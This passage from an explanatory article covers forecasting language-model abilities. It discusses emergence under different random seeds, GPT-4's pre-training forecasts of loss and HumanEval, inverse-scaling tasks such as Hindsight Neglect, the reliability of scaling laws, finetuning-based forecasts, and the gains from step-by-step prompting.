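parameters. A developer who knew η could calculate this in advance. Unfortunately, the way to learn η is to train a model that crosses it. The figure of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other developers either, because loss depends on the training text and on how a program cuts it into tokens.

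### The same model with a different random seed

Almost every curve in this dispute plots only one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the parameters' starting values and the order of the training examples.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most models either handled the longer numbers well or failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the models got larger.

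This can turn gradual change into an apparent threshold. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes. If many developers each train one model per size, about a third of them will see two failures and then two successes, and conclude that the skill appears at the third size. Nearly a quarter will see three failures and then a success, and place the threshold at the fourth. Zhao's team could produce either a smooth curve or a sudden jump by choosing which seed to plot.

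Zhao and colleagues did find a real minimum size. One-layer models never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and when the researchers varied depth, good results first appeared at three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so exact match didn't create them.

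Their test on a real language model is weaker evidence. Training one from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took the finished half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, randomised its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some of the 80 versions scored near zero and others 25% or more. A Qwen2.5 model three times larger scored around 25% or better with every seed.

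Guessing would score 25%, so the versions that scored near zero weren't giving valid answers. Chance mostly affected whether a model relearned the multiple-choice format, and had much less effect on whether it knew any law or history. Qwen2.5 could already do the task before the researchers damaged it.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) fills part of this gap by studying ordinary pretraining. It uses five models from the openly available Pythia family, with ten versions of each that began from different starting values. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random times during training, when a model learned which earlier tokens to draw on for the task. The largest model had 410 million parameters, so it's still unclear how much chance matters for a model a thousand times bigger.

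Zhao and colleagues also claim that, according to Schaeffer's paper, 8% of the breakthrough tasks in BIG-bench remain emergent. They seem to have misread the paper, in which 92% is the share of jumps that appeared under two scoring methods. The other 8% appeared under different methods, which may also exaggerate jumps, and nobody rescored all the tasks in either group.

### Whole answers and advance forecasts

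Some defenders of emergence accept the mathematical argument but don't think it matters. According to Quanta Magazine, Jason Wei replied that only the right answer counts in a task like arithmetic. A total with four correct digits out of five is no use to someone adding up a bill, and a program with one wrong token may not run. If the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 77%, people can suddenly use the model for something new, even if the underlying probabilities changed smoothly.

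This is a fair point about usefulness, but the change may still have been predictable. If the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly, a developer could extrapolate it and use the formula to work out when whole answers will become reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous scores for forecasting for a similar reason.

Small errors in such a forecast grow quickly with the length of the answer. For a program of 100 tokens, accuracy is 0.6% if p is 0.95, but 37% if p is 0.99 and 90% if p is 0.999. A developer who overestimated p by four percentage points could mistake a useless model for a fairly good one. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer's paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will improve abruptly, or when. In that sense, she said, the abilities are still unpredictable.

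Finding a smooth curve in past results also differs from forecasting with one. Schaeffer's team rescored existing models and knew which tasks the largest ones could do. A forecaster in 2019 would have had to choose the task, score and curve shape without that knowledge. A commenter made the same complaint in 2021 about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Someone can draw a trend line through earlier Go programs and call AlphaGo its continuation, but progress with the earlier method had stalled. The comment is reproduced in a LessWrong discussion that shares its title with the paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

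The rescored curves do contain useful information. Only forecasts with a recorded date can show whether anyone can pick the right curve beforehand, and OpenAI published one such attempt with GPT-4.

### What is still in dispute in 2026

Few researchers now defend either extreme. Schaeffer's side has shown that scoring by exact match or multiple choice can make steady improvement look like a jump, so a jump in one of these scores is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The other side has shown that some abilities stay at the level of guessing even under continuous scores, at least in the models that Du and Zhao trained. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe the position similarly in *Small-Scale Experiments*, writing that well-chosen scores can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it.

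It is less clear how common the irregular cases are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved predictably as loss fell. Among the rest, some scores jumped suddenly, some got worse with scale, some rose and fell, and some were too noisy to show a trend. Whether a task improved predictably also depended on the details of the experiment. Scores on a set of common-sense questions followed a clean curve in one study but went up and down in another, which had used fewer answer choices and differently built models. The 39% therefore applies to one collection of experiments and shouldn't be read as a general rate.

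Researchers also disagree about how far loss determines ability. Lourie's team assumes in a 2026 paper that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. Du's curves support this. Zhao's experiments suggest otherwise, because the training losses of the 80 versions of Qwen2.5 formed a single smooth cluster while their losses on MMLU questions split into separate groups.

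Both results could be right if luck matters only near the size at which a model can first learn a skill. Luck would then have little effect on old abilities in models well past that size, but it could still affect whether the largest model gains a new ability, since that model would by definition be near the threshold. Testing this directly would require training a very large model dozens of times with different seeds, which no developer has a commercial reason to pay for.

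## GPT-4 and the attempt to forecast abilities before training (2023–2026)

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published forecasts its researchers had made, before training ended, of the model's loss and of how well it would write short programs. OpenAI wrote in its announcement post, *GPT-4*, that this was its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict ahead of time.

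Researchers can train a small model many times with different settings, but a model like GPT-4 is too expensive for that, so OpenAI had a practical reason to make forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company built training methods that behave the same way at every scale, so that it could use small runs to predict the results of the large one. A final loss far from the forecast would have suggested that something had gone wrong.

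### A scaling law for loss

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of small models and then extend to larger ones. OpenAI used this one:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss and C is the computation used in training. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of computation can remove because text is partly unpredictable. After "Her favourite colour is", for example, even a perfect predictor has to divide its probability among several colours.

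Suppose that a company trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation, and that their losses are 2.75, 2.50 and 2.30. The loss falls by 0.25 and then by 0.20, so the second drop is 80% of the first. If every later drop is also 80% of the one before, the loss will fall by another 0.80 in total and never go below 1.50. The formula that fits these numbers is

L(C) = 1.25 × C^(−0.097) + 1.50

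For a model trained with a million units of computation, 10,000 times as much as the largest test model, the formula gives a loss of 1.83. A forecaster who left out the constant and assumed that every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by 8%, as the last one did, would predict 1.65.

### The forecast of loss

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast the model's loss on the company's internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a formula to models trained with about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation or less, and used no partial results from the GPT-4 run.

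OpenAI reports that the forecast was highly accurate, and shows this in a chart without giving a figure for the error. It plots computation relative to GPT-4's because it kept the model's size, data and computation secret. Outsiders can see that the point for GPT-4 lies on the curve but can't redo the calculation.

### The forecast of programming ability

The second forecast was more ambitious, because it concerned something that people want a model to do. OpenAI used HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems it had written to test Codex. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that, for a group of problems P, the pass rates of its models roughly followed

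−(average over P of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. The left-hand side is zero for a model that always succeeds and grows as the pass rate falls. The table shows some invented values, with α = 0.5, k = 0.2 and computation measured relative to the final model. The last column gives the pass rate that corresponds to the average logarithm.

| Computation | Left-hand side | Typical pass rate |
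|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 1/10,000 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.0 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% |

The improvement from 0.7% to 4% would be barely visible on an ordinary chart, but on the logarithmic scale it is larger than the improvement from 14% to 61%. The logarithmic scale lets researchers measure progress while the models still fail nearly every time. Schaeffer and colleagues later recommended looking for this sort of early signal.

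The method needs some successes, though, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and a pass rate of one in a million would take too many attempts to measure. OpenAI restricted the method to problems that every test model solved at least once in many attempts, and left out the 15 hardest problems. Those were the problems where a larger model was most likely to do something its predecessors couldn't. OpenAI had forecast how much an existing ability would improve, which is easier than forecasting whether a new one will appear.

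OpenAI sorted the other 149 problems into six groups by difficulty, based on the smaller models' results. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended, using only information from before the training began. The largest models behind these forecasts used about a thousandth of GPT-4's training computation. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* includes a chart for the third-easiest group, which has 23 problems, showing GPT-4's result very close to the forecast. OpenAI writes that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

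OpenAI doesn't explain the miss. One possible reason is that the HumanEval formula, unlike the one for loss, has no constant, so it implies that the pass rate approaches 100% as computation grows. If a few of the easy problems have ambiguous instructions, even an excellent model will sometimes fail them, and these failures would matter most where the predicted pass rate was already close to 100%.

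The forecast also didn't cover GPT-4's headline score on HumanEval, which was 67%, up from 48% for GPT-3.5. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which doesn't determine the average pass rate. A model that passes each of two problems 30% of the time has the same average logarithm as one that passes them 90% and 10% of the time, but their average pass rates are 30% and 50%.

The result is still impressive, because OpenAI extrapolated a thousandfold and got close on most of the problems it tried. But it was one test, OpenAI published the forecasts only after it knew the results, and programming was the only ability it reported forecasting. The technical report contains no forecast of GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam, which was around the 90th percentile, up from around the 10th for GPT-3.5.

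Outsiders had much less information. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares its writer's earlier forecast of GPT-4's loss, 1.87 per word, with an estimate of 1.85. The estimate came from converting GPT-4's score of 86.4% on the MMLU exam into a loss, using the same data that had linked loss to MMLU, so the real loss could have been quite different despite the close match.

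### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI's report also includes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. It came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. The contest drew 99 entries and gave prizes to 11, which *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail.

The task is called Hindsight Neglect. In one question, David can play a game with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He plays and earns $5. Did he make the right decision? On average the game pays

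0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70

so the answer is no, and David was lucky.

The prompt starts with ten solved examples, in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The answers given are correct, but a model could reach them either by working out the average payoff or by just checking who won. The two methods give different answers to the final question.

The smallest models got about half the questions right, no better than guessing. Accuracy dropped below half starting at around 10²² FLOPs of training computation. A forecaster with only those results would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse. OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend, and McKenzie and colleagues report that it did well on the task.

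By then there was some evidence that such trends could reverse. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, had tested Google's PaLM on the 11 winning tasks. PaLM's largest version used about five times as much computation as any model in the original contest. As PaLM got larger, its scores fell and then rose on six tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four.

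Wei and colleagues offer an explanation that they call speculative. Each of these tasks contains an easier "distractor task" that leads to the wrong answer. In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor task is checking who won. Small models can't do either task, so they guess. Medium-sized models have learned only the distractor task and apply it consistently, so they score lower than they would by guessing. The largest models can do the real task. If this is right, the falling scores were a sign of progress, because a model has to learn a pattern in the examples before the pattern can mislead it.

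Size may not have caused GPT-4's recovery. McKenzie and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the GPT-4 model OpenAI tested on Hindsight Neglect had received further training from human feedback. PaLM's recovery is better evidence of an effect of size, because Wei and colleagues compared different sizes of the same model.

Recovery isn't guaranteed either. On several tasks where PaLM improved again, its largest version was still no better than its smallest. On a task about ignoring instructions hidden in a text, McKenzie and colleagues found that performance first improved with scale and then got worse.

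In 2026, researchers were still finding tasks on which bigger models do worse. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) studies language models that forecast events and reports a decline in performance that has not reversed even in the most capable models. The decline appears under one standard scoring rule, but under another the same outputs score better as capability increases.

*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares larger and smaller versions of openly available models that process images and text. The larger model did better in 75% of the comparisons, but the study identified 375 cases where it did worse. About a quarter of those cases remained when both models were prompted to reason step by step. The models in each pair can differ in training as well as size, so size may not explain all of the cases.

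### Why a good forecast of loss isn't enough

The Hindsight Neglect results contain a structural break, a point where the formula that describes one part of a curve stops applying. The MMLU scores that Du and colleagues plotted also have one, at the loss where models begin to score above chance. Even a careful fit to the points on one side of a break cannot predict what happens on the other. Loss has shown no such break over a very wide range of computation, which is the main reason it is easier to forecast.

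*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces an additional problem with forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. If the wrong options get 25%, 25% and 20%, the model is marked correct. If they get 45%, 15% and 10%, it is marked wrong. The loss on the right answer is 1.2 in both cases. Even a forecaster who could predict this loss exactly would also need to predict how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong options.

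Small models are also a noisy guide to large ones. In the invented example above, suppose the third loss were 2.31 instead of 2.30. The drops would then be 0.25 and 0.19, and the same calculation would put the final model's loss at 1.91 instead of 1.83. An error of 0.01 in one measurement changes the forecast by 0.08 because it changes the estimate of the irreducible loss. Forecasters can reduce this problem by training more small models, but this is worthwhile only if those models are cheap, and the cheapest models are the furthest in scale from the one being forecast.

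Lourie and colleagues investigated this noise in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many settings, such as learning rates, and used the best results at each size to fit a scaling law. They could not find a reliable law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size. The law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than larger ones, so a researcher who tries only a few combinations may be measuring the effect of bad settings more than the effect of size.

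Long-range forecasts from small models are unreliable even when the models are well tuned. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the scaling law to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further from it. They also compared two versions of the standard language-model design. When they assumed that both had the same irreducible loss, one stayed ahead at every scale, but when they let the irreducible losses differ, the other eventually overtook it. They couldn't tell from the data which assumption was right.

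A forecast also depends on the large model differing from the small ones only in size, but developers often change the training data too. GPT-4 solved 92% of a set of grade-school maths problems called GSM8K, compared with 57% for GPT-3.5. But OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data. Nobody could have predicted the 92% by extrapolating from models that hadn't seen those problems, and it's hard to say how much of the gain came from scale.

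Changing the data can also make losses hard to compare. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues compared how well models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, answered questions about a conversation. When they measured each model's loss on text from C4, the RedPajama models did better on the questions than C4 models with the same loss. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models did better, even though the models and their answers were the same.

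Finally, a model usually goes through further training after pretraining. OpenAI found that training from human feedback hardly changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions. Later post-training methods improved models much more, and a scaling law for pretraining can't include gains from a method that nobody has invented yet.

### What the figure of 39% counts

Lourie and colleagues classified 39% of tasks as scaling predictably. They plotted accuracy on each task against loss, using models that Gadre and others had trained on several datasets, and counted a task as predictable if the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss.

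The 39% figure is therefore a share of tasks, not a success rate for forecasts, since nobody in the study made any. A more complicated curve might still predict performance on a task that failed the test, and the trend for a task that passed could stop holding at a larger scale.

Some of the irregularity also comes from how researchers choose their models. On a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, Gadre's models showed a trend, while a second group's showed none. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to the second group's models having losses that were too close together. A developer that trained only those models would have wrongly concluded that BoolQ scores don't depend on scale. Lourie and colleagues say their finding describes current practice, and they think better techniques might make forecasts more reliable.

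### Training small models on the task

OpenAI's method can't forecast an ability that the small models lack. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a partial solution. They took models that were still guessing at a task and trained them further on it. This shifted the point at which models begin to succeed towards weaker models, and using more examples shifted it further.

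They describe a model's score with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the model starts to improve. The researchers estimate E for different amounts of further training, then extrapolate to almost no further training.

Suppose that models start to succeed at a loss of 2.1 after training on 2,000 examples, at 2.0 after 500 and at 1.9 after 125. Each time the number of examples falls to a quarter, the required loss falls by 0.1. Extending this pattern to the five examples in a few-shot prompt gives a loss of about 1.67. A model that has reached 1.67 should then be able to do the task with just a prompt. (Snell and colleagues use a slightly more flexible curve, in which E depends on a power of the logarithm of the number of examples.)

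They tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, a set of common-sense questions and a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted their curves to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training, nearly all of which still scored at about chance level, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts of E were within 0.1 of the true value.

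A forecast could miss by 0.1 and count as a success, but at the scale of Meta's LLaMA 2, that error would make the required size wrong by a factor of two or more. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues estimated that lowering LLaMA 2's loss by 0.15 would require increasing the model from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. Many of their forecasts missed by much less than 0.1, however.

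The method also can't forecast very far ahead. To find out how early it works, the researchers removed the most advanced models from the data. They could forecast MMLU and GSM8K with about a quarter of the computation that a model needs to start improving on each test, but they needed around half for the other two tests. They acknowledge that this falls far short of the thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4, although OpenAI was solving an easier problem.

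In the LLaMA 2 experiment, Snell and colleagues tried to forecast a harder ability, solving a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model solved 0.16% of them at the first attempt. They forecast that a version with about 325 billion parameters (likely range 250 to 500 billion) would start to make real progress. The forecast remains untested because checking it would require a model of that size trained on the same kind of data as LLaMA 2.

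This seems a promising way to look for a dangerous ability that a developer already has in mind. It needs a test and a few hundred training examples, so it could not have warned OpenAI about an ability nobody had thought to test, such as GPT-3's programming. Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those that take many steps.

### Learning to forecast from past training runs

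In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network, NeuNeu, instead of a chosen formula to predict how a language model's scores will develop. They trained it on data from 144 training runs of openly available models, with scores on 66 tasks recorded throughout each run.

NeuNeu forecasts the rest of a new run's scores from those in the first fifth of the run and the probabilities that the model gave to each of 256,000 tokens of text. Average loss omits most of the detail in these probabilities. For example, two models can have the same average even if one does well on code and badly on fiction and the other does the reverse.

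NeuNeu's forecasts were wrong by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss. NeuNeu also worked on 13 tasks left out of its training and on models with up to 12 billion parameters, although the largest model it had trained on had 1 billion. Most of the improvement came from learning how scores typically develop, and only about a tenth came from the token probabilities.

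Many of these models' scores hardly change, so even a crude forecast can have a small error. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from the earlier runs would have given an error of only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for NeuNeu. On BoolQ, NeuNeu's error was 5.3 points. A better test of its usefulness is picking the better of two runs from their first fifth. NeuNeu did this correctly 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the S-shaped curve and 50% for guessing.

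The table compares how far each method extrapolated. The third column shows how many times more computation the target had than the largest model, or the part of a training run, used to make the forecast.

| Forecast | What it predicted | Computation ahead | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, loss | GPT-4's loss on code | About 10,000 times | Small, no figure given |
| OpenAI, HumanEval | Average log pass rate, without the 15 hardest problems | About 1,000 times | Small except on the easiest problems, no figure given |
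| Snell and colleagues | Loss at which a model stops guessing | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Under 0.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | Scores later in the same run | Up to 5 times | 2.0 percentage points |

NeuNeu can't make a forecast until the developer has done a fifth of the training. A forecast at that point would still help a company prepare safeguards before the model was finished. But Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu only on tasks with a fixed set of answers, and on models far smaller than the ones that worry regulators.

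### Equal loss, equal abilities

*Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, relies on the claim that models with equal loss on the same data have equal abilities. The claim comes from a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and others, who found that it held across different model sizes, settings, designs and ways of splitting text into tokens. Lourie and colleagues also found that it held, but they checked it only on a few easy tasks with small models.

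If the claim is true, a developer can improve its models without forecasting any abilities, by looking for the design that reaches a given loss at the lowest cost, because the abilities will come with that loss. It could also skip some safety testing, because a new model with the same data and loss as an old one should have the same dangerous abilities.

Developers can't use this claim to predict which abilities the most capable models will have, because a model with a lower loss than any before it has no tested counterpart at the same loss. The claim also holds only while the training data stays the same, and developers rarely keep the same data from one generation of models to the next.

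### Steady averages and surprising benchmarks

Average performance across many benchmarks is easier to forecast than performance on a single one. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts, found in 2026 that the experts' forecasts for individual benchmarks had been far off.

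Both can be true, because a benchmark can go from almost impossible to almost solved while the index rises at a constant rate. The earlier formula from educational testing, σ(a(θ − b)), shows how. Suppose θ, a model's score on the index, rises by 15 points a year, and a benchmark has difficulty b = 160 and sharpness a = 0.2. A model at 145 would get 5% of the questions right. A year later, a model at 160 would get 50%, and a year after that, one at 175 would get 95%.

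A forecaster who predicts the index perfectly but thinks the benchmark's difficulty is 170 would predict 12% for the model at 160 and be wrong by 38 points. Difficulty is hard to judge in advance, especially when every existing model scores close to zero.

GPT-4's exam results show uneven progress across tests. It did far better than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam and scored 4 out of 5 in Advanced Placement calculus, where GPT-3.5 had scored 1. Both models scored 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature. OpenAI also included two school mathematics contests. GPT-4 scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5 on one and twice as high on the other.

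Averages hide these differences because unrelated errors partly cancel out. If a forecaster misses each of 40 benchmarks by about 15 points, and the misses are independent, the forecast of their average will typically be wrong by only

15 ÷ √40 ≈ 2.4 points

Someone who expected the index to rise by 10 points a year instead of 15 would make forecasts that were too low for nearly every benchmark, so the errors wouldn't cancel. The experts seem to have made this kind of mistake too, since the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Better forecasts of the average would fix that error but wouldn't help anyone judge how hard a particular task is.

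## Step-by-step prompting: abilities found after training (2022–2026)

Developers can underestimate what a model can do even after they have finished training it. In 2022, researchers found that some large language models, without retraining, solved several times as many arithmetic word problems when the prompt got them to write out their working.

### One problem with and without working

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that was asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt began with a solved problem about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3. When the solution gave only the answer, 11, the model wrongly answered 27 to the apple problem. When the solution also explained that two cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11,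 the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and so got the right answer.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes examples worked out step by step. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for nearly all of their maths tests.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that the examples weren't necessary. They started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. Then they added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to get a final number.

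The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step problems, and on the harder GSM8K. The GPT-3 model is text-davinci-002, a later version that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. The first and third rows are from Wei's experiments, and the other two are from Kojima's.

| Model and prompt | MultiArith, answer only | MultiArith, with steps | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with steps |
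|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, eight examples | 33.8 | 91.7 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 17.7 | 78.7 | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| PaLM, eight examples | 42.2 | 94.7 | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| PaLM, no examples | 25.5 | 66.1 | 12.5 | 43.0 |

Kojima's five-word instruction, "Let's think step by step", helped GPT-3 much more than eight example problems that gave answers but no working. The wording mattered. On MultiArith, "Let's think" scored 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automatic search that found a longer prompt that did better than Kojima's. It began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and raised the scores to 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K.

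Some gains on other tasks are less impressive than they look. In one yes-or-no task, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone. Writing out steps raised GPT-3's score from 12.8% to 91.4%. But guessing would score about 50%, and the model got 53.8% without steps when Kojima and colleagues removed the words "(Yes or No)" from the prompt. On a set of common-sense questions, writing out steps lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%. The model sometimes reasoned sensibly and then named several options instead of one.

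### How long the ability went unnoticed

OpenAI began giving people access to GPT-3 in mid-2020, about a year and a half before Wei's paper and nearly two years before Kojima's. The version in the table was a newer one with training data up to June 2021, so it was less than a year old when Kojima and colleagues published. But they also report big gains for the original GPT-3, so users had had access to some of this ability since 2020.

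Others had come close to finding it. Researchers had been training models to write out solutions to maths problems since at least 2017. In 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell suggested the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" but didn't measure its effect across a range of tasks. It was about a year before anyone showed how well the technique worked. When Kojima and colleagues tried Reynolds and McDonell's prompt on MultiArith, it scored 72.2%.

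The ability was probably unintended. Kojima and colleagues found no sign in OpenAI's published description that the instruction training was designed to teach multi-step reasoning, though they note that much about the models' training data is secret. The models had very likely learned from some of the many worked solutions to maths problems on the web.

### Why writing out steps helps

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to answer immediately, it must solve the whole problem within that limit. If it first writes "23 − 20 = 3", the 3 becomes part of the text it is continuing, and it only has to add 6.

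Wei and colleagues tested other explanations using Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. The model solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems with ordinary examples and 14.3% with examples that included reasoning steps.

- If the extra tokens helped only by giving the model more computation, a row of dots before the answer should work too. It scored 6.4%.
- If the steps only brought relevant knowledge to the surface, examples that gave the explanation after the answer should also help. They scored 6.1%.
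- If the model only needed to write down the right equation, examples with just an equation should be enough. They scored 5.4%, although they did help on easier problems.

The second result is the most convincing, because the model saw the same explanations in a different order. The dots are a weaker test, since LaMDA had no training in how to use them.

### Why the gain depended on size

The next table shows MultiArith scores with eight examples.

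| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 8.7 | 32.4 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 7.6 | 44.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 33.8 | 91.7 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 7.3 | 73.7 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 42.2 | 94.7 |

Wei and colleagues' PaLM results don't fit their conclusion that step-by-step prompting helps only at around 100 billion parameters. With this prompting, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score rose tenfold on MultiArith and threefold on GSM8K. Their GPT-3 comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI had used newer data for the largest model's instruction training.

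Still, bigger models clearly gained more. Part of the reason is that each step, like each token in a long answer, is another chance to go wrong, so a model with unreliable steps gains little from writing them down. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right half the time will solve 6% of four-step problems, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve 66%.

The errors fit this explanation. One problem was to work out how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24, while the largest PaLM converted the length to 48 inches and got 8. Wei and colleagues also noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer.

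The benefit of step-by-step prompting is hard to forecast from small models. Someone who had tried it only on the smaller LaMDA and GPT-3 models would have concluded that it makes performance worse.

### Tools, more attempts and further training

Step-by-step prompting is one form of elicitation. Another is using languages' native names in prompts, which improved PaLM's translations. Tools can also help. Wei and colleagues used a calculator program to redo the arithmetic in the models' written steps. On a collection of word problems that includes MultiArith, this raised the score of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model, from 19.1% to 42.7%. UL2 had often set up the right calculation but made arithmetic errors.

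A user can also use more computation on each question, for example by having the model solve it many times and taking the most common answer. With Kojima's prompt, this method raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 43.0% to 70.1%. The same PaLM model scored from 12.5% to 74.4% depending only on the prompt and the number of attempts.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on a common scale. Suppose that a model trained with computation C performs better after an enhancement, and that matching the improved score without the enhancement would take training computation C′. The compute-equivalent gain is then

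CEG = C′ / C

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and maths. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computation to train, so the tools improved Toolformer's results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

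| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts and maths | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a second model | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

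These costs are low enough that more people could afford to improve a model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4. Further training at 0.01% to 1% of that would cost between $5,000 and $500,000.

The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from other papers, many of them by researchers who were introducing the enhancement and had good reason to choose tests that favored it. The measure also produces huge values when ordinary scores barely improve with size. Without step-by-step prompting, LaMDA gained only 2.4 points on MultiArith between 8 and 137 billion parameters, so almost any useful prompt would look equivalent to an enormous amount of training. The estimates are better evidence that improvements that take little compute are common than of the size of any one improvement.

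### Models with equal pretraining

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, provide broader and more recent evidence. They collected scores for about 5,000 openly available models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed after further training. They treat this as what developers can realistically attain, and fit it with an S-shaped curve:

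attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

Here z is the logarithm of the pretraining computation, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each test. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the attainable score is 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 54% on difficult maths problems.

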